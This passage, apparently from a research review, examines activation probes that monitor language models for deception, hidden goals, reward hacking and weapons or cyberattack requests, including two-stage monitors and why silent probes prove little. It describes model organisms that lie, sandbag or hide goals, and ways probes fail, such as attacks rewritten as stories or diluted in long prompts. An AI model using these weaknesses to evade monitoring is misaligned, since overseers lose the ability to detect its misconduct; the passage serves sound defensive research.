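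The gains in the right-hand column overestimate what a user could expect. For each dataset, the researchers ran all the targeted probes on the test data and reported the best one. With many probes and as few as 54 examples in a dataset, some would score well by luck. The researchers also caution that the instructions may differ in ways unrelated to the kind of deception each one names.

Even the best targeted probes scored well below probes trained on the test datasets themselves, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The researchers, who titled a later version of the paper *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception that a developer worries about.

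### Varying the style of the training data

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested whether probes still work when the style of the text changes. Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters answered factual questions under instructions to tell the truth or to lie. Probes on the last token of the answer had AUROCs of at least 0.998. When the same probes were tested on eight new styles, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and sarcasm, their average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, about chance, for the largest.

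Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data raised the AUROC on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983. The probes had never seen those other styles, so the improvement did not come from memorising what lies look like in each style. As in the two-cue example, the added styles made the surface cue unreliable in training, so the probe had to rely on something else. The largest model had seemed the hardest to monitor because the training data was narrow.

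The experiment can't show whether the probe detects lying or the instruction to lie. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had not followed the instruction. A probe that detects the instruction would do well in every style.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction, but its evidence shows only that the first principal component doesn't capture deception well. Probes restricted to that component had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five components exceeded 0.90. A single direction can combine several components, and every linear probe uses a single direction, including those that scored 0.998.

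The paper's stronger evidence is that probes trained on one kind of deception did poorly on others, even when the researchers retrained them at the layer that suited the new kind. But poor transfer alone can't show that two kinds of deception have no direction in common. Yoo and Skapars's role-play probes also transferred poorly, even though there was a direction that worked on both datasets.

### One hyperplane for each dataset or one for all

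Finding a separate probe that works on each of ten datasets also doesn't show that one hyperplane works for all of them. Take the earlier model of lying, where activations are b·u + a·v for belief b and assertion a. Suppose one dataset contains only statements that the language model believes. Honest replies are at u + v and lies are at u − v, so a probe along −v separates them perfectly. Suppose another dataset contains only statements that the language model disbelieves. Honest replies are then at −u − v and lies are at −u + v, so a probe along +v separates them perfectly. Each probe has an AUROC of 0 on the other dataset, and the combined data form an XOR, so no hyperplane can separate all the honest replies from all the lies.

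Real datasets may differ in the kind of lie they contain. Someone who hides insider trading denies something true, while a model that deliberately underperforms on a test asserts something false. A probe that learned to detect denials would catch the lie about insider trading but miss the false test answers.

Two datasets can also share a direction but not a hyperplane. This happens when lies score higher than honest replies in both datasets, but the scores in one are so much higher overall that no single threshold works for both. The AUROC on each dataset doesn't show whether a shared threshold exists.

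A direction that works a little on every dataset is easy to find by chance. Each dataset has a difference vector, the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. A probe scores lies higher on average in every dataset if its direction has a positive dot product with every difference vector. By Cover's argument, such a direction always exists when the difference vectors are linearly independent. Ten difference vectors in a layer with thousands of dimensions almost certainly are. If an eleventh is independent of those ten, some directions that work on the first ten datasets will score its lies higher on average and others will score them lower, however many transcripts the first ten contained. Reducing this ambiguity requires more kinds of deception in the training data, rather than more transcripts of the same kinds.

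Some results suggest that the differences are related. The probe restricted to 19 components was a single direction, and it beat the ordinary role-play probe on all three new datasets, though only slightly on sandbagging. Hollinsworth and colleagues' linear probe also worked on hidden-goal lies, which were absent from its training data. But Yoo and Skapars selected mostly different components for each new dataset, and only five were useful for more than one. They did not test whether a single selection could match the separate ones on all three.

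Two comparisons on the ten datasets of Natarajan and colleagues would help to settle whether a common hyperplane can separate deceptive from honest examples in all of them. The first would train one linear probe on all ten datasets and compare it, at a single threshold, with ten separate probes on new examples. If the joint probe did much worse, a common hyperplane probably does not exist at that layer. The second would train a joint probe on nine datasets and test it on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. If the joint probe matched the separate ones in the first comparison but failed on each omitted dataset in the second, that would mean a common hyperplane exists but nine kinds of deception are too few to find it.

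## What does this imply for monitoring models with probes?

More varied training data can help a probe that has learned the wrong direction, but it won't help one that has a badly placed threshold or reads a layer where the information doesn't exist. When a monitor fails on new data, its developer therefore has to find the cause before choosing a remedy.

### Diagnosing a failed probe

| Cause | Test on the new data | Result that points to this cause | Remedy |
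|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Label a sample again by an independent method | Most of the probe's errors are examples whose labels change | Correct the labels and score the probe again |
| Wrong threshold | Compute the AUROC, then reset the threshold on harmless examples | The AUROC is high, and the low catch rate rises after the reset | Keep the new threshold |
| Wrong hyperplane | Train the same kind of linear probe on the new data | The new probe works on examples kept out of its training | Train on more varied data |
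| Information present but not linear | Train a linear and a non-linear probe on the same activations | Only the non-linear probe works | Use the non-linear probe, or try another layer |
| Information absent | Train expressive probes on many layers and tokens | They all fail | Use another kind of monitor |

It makes sense to check the labels first, because wrong labels can produce the same poor results as any other cause. Cooney and colleagues used a second model to check the labels in one benchmark. If that model was right about every label it disputed, a perfect lie detector would appear to catch only 66% of the lies in the benchmark, with a false-positive rate of 13%, and retraining could not improve the detector.

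Relabelling helps only if the second method doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Li and colleagues had three language models judge replies to users who pressed for agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two of the judges agreed at 0.80, but the third agreed with them at only 0.24 and 0.28. Agreement this low shows that a label is unreliable, but even judges that agree closely can be making the same mistakes.

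A probe with a high AUROC can have a low catch rate because the threshold is in the wrong place, or because the top-scoring harmless examples outrank many of the positives. In the second case, no threshold gives both few false alarms and a high catch rate. Resetting the threshold distinguishes the two cases, and it requires only harmless examples from the new source. Unlabelled traffic also works if positives are rare enough. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the positives barely affect a threshold set for 1% false positives, but they could distort one set for 0.01%, because they could make up most of the top 0.01% of scores.

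Testing whether a probe has the wrong hyperplane requires training a new probe on labelled examples of the new kind, and almost none exist for strategic deception in deployed models. The new probe may also succeed by learning surface cues in the new dataset. The test is easier when the model changes but the task stays the same, because the labelled prompts can be reused. Tsatsos trained a new probe on each successor of a base model and treated its score as the ceiling for the old probe.

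A comparison of linear and non-linear probes is fair only if both use the same tokens and layers and combine them in the same way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid such requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of them, while the non-linear probe they eventually selected missed 3%.

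Averaging over the whole prompt caused this failure, so it isn't evidence that the concept is non-linear. An attack of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average. A non-linear attention probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 88% of attacks, while another linear probe, which used the highest value of a running average, missed only 1.7%. However, that linear probe raised false alarms on 13.6% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

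If a linear probe trained on the new data performs at chance, comparing the class means is also useful, because standard training does not produce a working probe when the means are equal.

Even if every expressive probe fails, the activations may still contain the information. One useful control is to train the same probes on another subtle property that the activations are known to contain. If they fail on that too, the problem is probably the probes. The model's behaviour can also provide evidence. For example, a model organism that chooses French word endings to fit the user's gender must represent that gender while translating, though perhaps not when it later denies knowing it.

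### False alarms when harm is rare

Llorente-Saguer's probes caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. If a developer ran such a probe on a million requests, 100 of them harmful, it would catch about 80 of the harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 126 would be real.

The developer could raise the threshold or send flagged requests to a second, more expensive check. In the table, the second check is assumed to catch 90% of the harmful requests it receives and flag 1% of the harmless ones, with errors independent of the probe's. The probe's catch rates at other thresholds are estimated by assuming that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width.

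| Monitor | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Requests the second check reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at 1% false positives | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | none |
| Probe at 0.01% false positives | 29 | 100 | 22% | none |
| Second check on everything | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,000,000 |
| Probe at 1%, then second check | 72 | 100 | 42% | about 10,000 |
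| Probe at 5.5%, then second check | 85 | 550 | 13% | about 55,000 |

With a limit of 100 false alarms, the probe alone catches 29 harmful requests, while the probe and the second check together catch 72. The second check runs on only 1% of the traffic, so it can use up to a hundred times as much compute per request as a check that runs on everything. But it can't catch harmful requests that the probe doesn't flag, so the probe should have a loose threshold, as in the last row.

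The gain depends heavily on the two stages making independent errors. If harmless requests that sound alarming trigger both stages, the second check might flag 20% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%. The fourth row would then have 2,000 false alarms, and only 3.5% of all alarms would be real.

Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a monitor's rate is below 0.01%, a developer needs about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. Most test sets in research on probes are far smaller.

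### Anthropic's linear probe

Anthropic has tested a two-stage monitor of this kind on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the conversation as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

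The researchers ran the system on production traffic for a month without acting on its decisions. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Even if all the requests it would have refused were harmless, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%.

They also paid people to attack this system and three earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

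| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

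The probe clearly reduced the system's cost, but the evidence that it also made the system more robust is weak because so few vulnerabilities were found. Even if the last system were exactly as vulnerable as the one above it, attackers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts almost half the time.

The main reason for using a linear probe was that it needs little computation. For a model with 46 layers of width 4,096, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate language model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion. The probe also made different mistakes from the text classifiers. On attempted attacks, its scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. It is therefore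 more reasonable to assume independent errors for a probe and a text classifier than for two text classifiers, though the errors still overlap.

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe to monitor text during generation. Each training label covered a whole exchange, but the probe had to score every token before seeing the rest. If a harmful and a harmless exchange share the same harmless opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening. To avoid this, they gave each token a weight in the loss that grows exponentially with its current score, so tokens the probe already scores as harmless count for little and confident false alarms count heavily. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. Each change reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and combining them reduced it most.

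### Google's attention probe

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a non-linear probe to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wanted a probe that could handle very long prompts after training only on short ones, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. In their probe, a small neural network transforms each token's activation. Ten attention heads then compute weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and the probe uses the highest averages.

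The monitors' weighted error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, was 6.2% for the linear probe that averaged over the prompt, 2.6% for the selected probe, and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier. The selected probe still flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, or 7,000 in a million, so it too would need a second stage.

In their two-stage version, unlike Anthropic's, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Flash reads only the prompts in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the error bars are wide. These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

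Li and colleagues tested a similar arrangement offline. Sending 35% of the items to language-model judges preserved 99% of the judges' AUROC, but they chose that percentage using the same data. They also note that AUROC doesn't measure how many unsafe cases get through.

### Monitors for a model's own misconduct

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. The probes use a linear direction, computed as a difference of means from simple synthetic code examples. A single direction is easy to inspect. Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most and found passages about computers built to do well on speed tests and about a program that cheated by hiding information for later. The company reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and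 catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

Base rates are much less of a problem when monitoring for reward hacking. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. At a base rate of 50%, if a probe caught 79.7% of cases with 1% false positives, almost 99% of its alarms would be correct. But a developer could not use unlabelled runs to set the threshold, since at least half of them would be positives.

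OpenAI monitors its own agents inside the company, also using probes as a low-compute first stage. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are "Layer 0". The layers above them are a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

### Linear or more expressive?

Using a probe instead of a language model saves a lot of compute even if the probe is a small non-linear one, so compute is a poor reason to prefer a linear probe. At width 4,096, the MLP probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues, which has 256 hidden units, needs about two million operations per token and layer. That is thousands of times fewer than a language model with four billion parameters needs per token.

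The better argument for linear probes is that they are more predictable. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, whereas the result of training a non-linear probe depends on its random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 different starts and kept the one that did best on validation data. Even so, one design with 20 heads caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

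Linear probes can overfit, especially when they read many layers at once. A probe on 46 layers of width 4,096 has about 188,000 weights, so by Cover's theorem it could separate about 377,000 randomly labelled examples. Guarding against overfitting therefore requires penalizing the probe's weights and testing it on new kinds of data.

Linear probes also seem to need fewer training examples. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on about a quarter of their data and found that using more did not help. More expressive probes can make better use of a large dataset, as they did in the deception experiments with hints and on Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes that combine many tokens and layers. They tested their covariance probe on agents, based on a large Qwen model, that secretly pursued a second task. With both detectors at a 1% false positive rate, the probe flagged 25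 to 28 percentage points more of the offending steps than Kimi K3 did by reading the transcript. But they set each detector's threshold on the test data, so both detectors' catch rates are probably higher than they would be in deployment.

Much of the advantage of expressive probes may come from which activations they read and how they pool them, as with the long prompts. A linear probe that reads several layers and takes the highest average score over short windows is therefore a sensible first choice. Taking the maximum is a non-linear step, but it adds no weights to train. A more expressive probe is worth using if it catches more cases at the same false-positive rate on kinds of data not seen in training.

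### What a silent probe establishes

In a safety argument, a developer may want to cite the absence of alarms as evidence that a model isn't deceiving anyone. How much this is worth depends mostly on the catch rate:

odds of deception after silence = odds before × (1 − catch rate)/(1 − false-positive rate).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the model denies having one. On the hidden-goal organisms, the transformer probe detected a median of 40% of such lies with a 2% false positive rate. If the probe does not flag the denial, the probability of a hidden goal falls only from 10% to 6.4%. With the 94% detection rate from the Bird Labs organism, it would fall to 0.7%.

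Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they help as one auditing tool among many, which requires only a modest catch rate. The strong hope is that they support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". Suppose a probe with a 2% false positive rate doesn't flag a model. To justify such a claim, the probe would need a catch rate of about 95% if the prior chance of a hidden goal was 50%, or 54% if it was 10%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors don't meet the strong standard. Later results on the same model organisms are better, but catch rates vary too much between organisms for a developer to know which one applies to a new model.

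A probe that misses one lie is likely to miss similar ones, so asking more questions helps less than it would if each were an independent test. Suppose the probe can never detect a quarter of possible hidden goals. Even if enough questions without an alarm ruled out all the others, a 10% chance that the model has a hidden goal would fall only to 2.7%.

The developer also has to measure the catch rate under conditions like those in which they will rely on the probe not firing. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed 9% of ordinary short attacks but 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Li and colleagues altered the activations directly, which reversed the probes' rankings in all ten configurations they tested. Ordinary users can't alter activations, but the result shows that a high AUROC doesn't imply robustness. Training pressure on a model can also change what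 probes read from it.

A silent probe is also evidence only about what the probe can detect. A probe for statements the model believes are false should stay silent when the model misleads someone with true statements, sabotages a task without lying about it, or repeats a falsehood that it believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that a harmful goal may belong to a persona that isn't active during the test. The Bird Labs organism had its goal only with enterprise customers, so a silent probe in a conversation with a free customer is little evidence about conversations with other customers.

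*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes claims for independent evaluators to test, including that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and that they are trustworthy. An absence of alerts supports none of these claims, since a monitor that is switched off or cannot detect anything also raises no alerts. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". To learn how much an absence of alerts tells them, developers have to test a monitor on cases it ought to catch. OpenAI does this with recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The resulting catch rate can go into the formula above, but only for misconduct that resembles the test cases.
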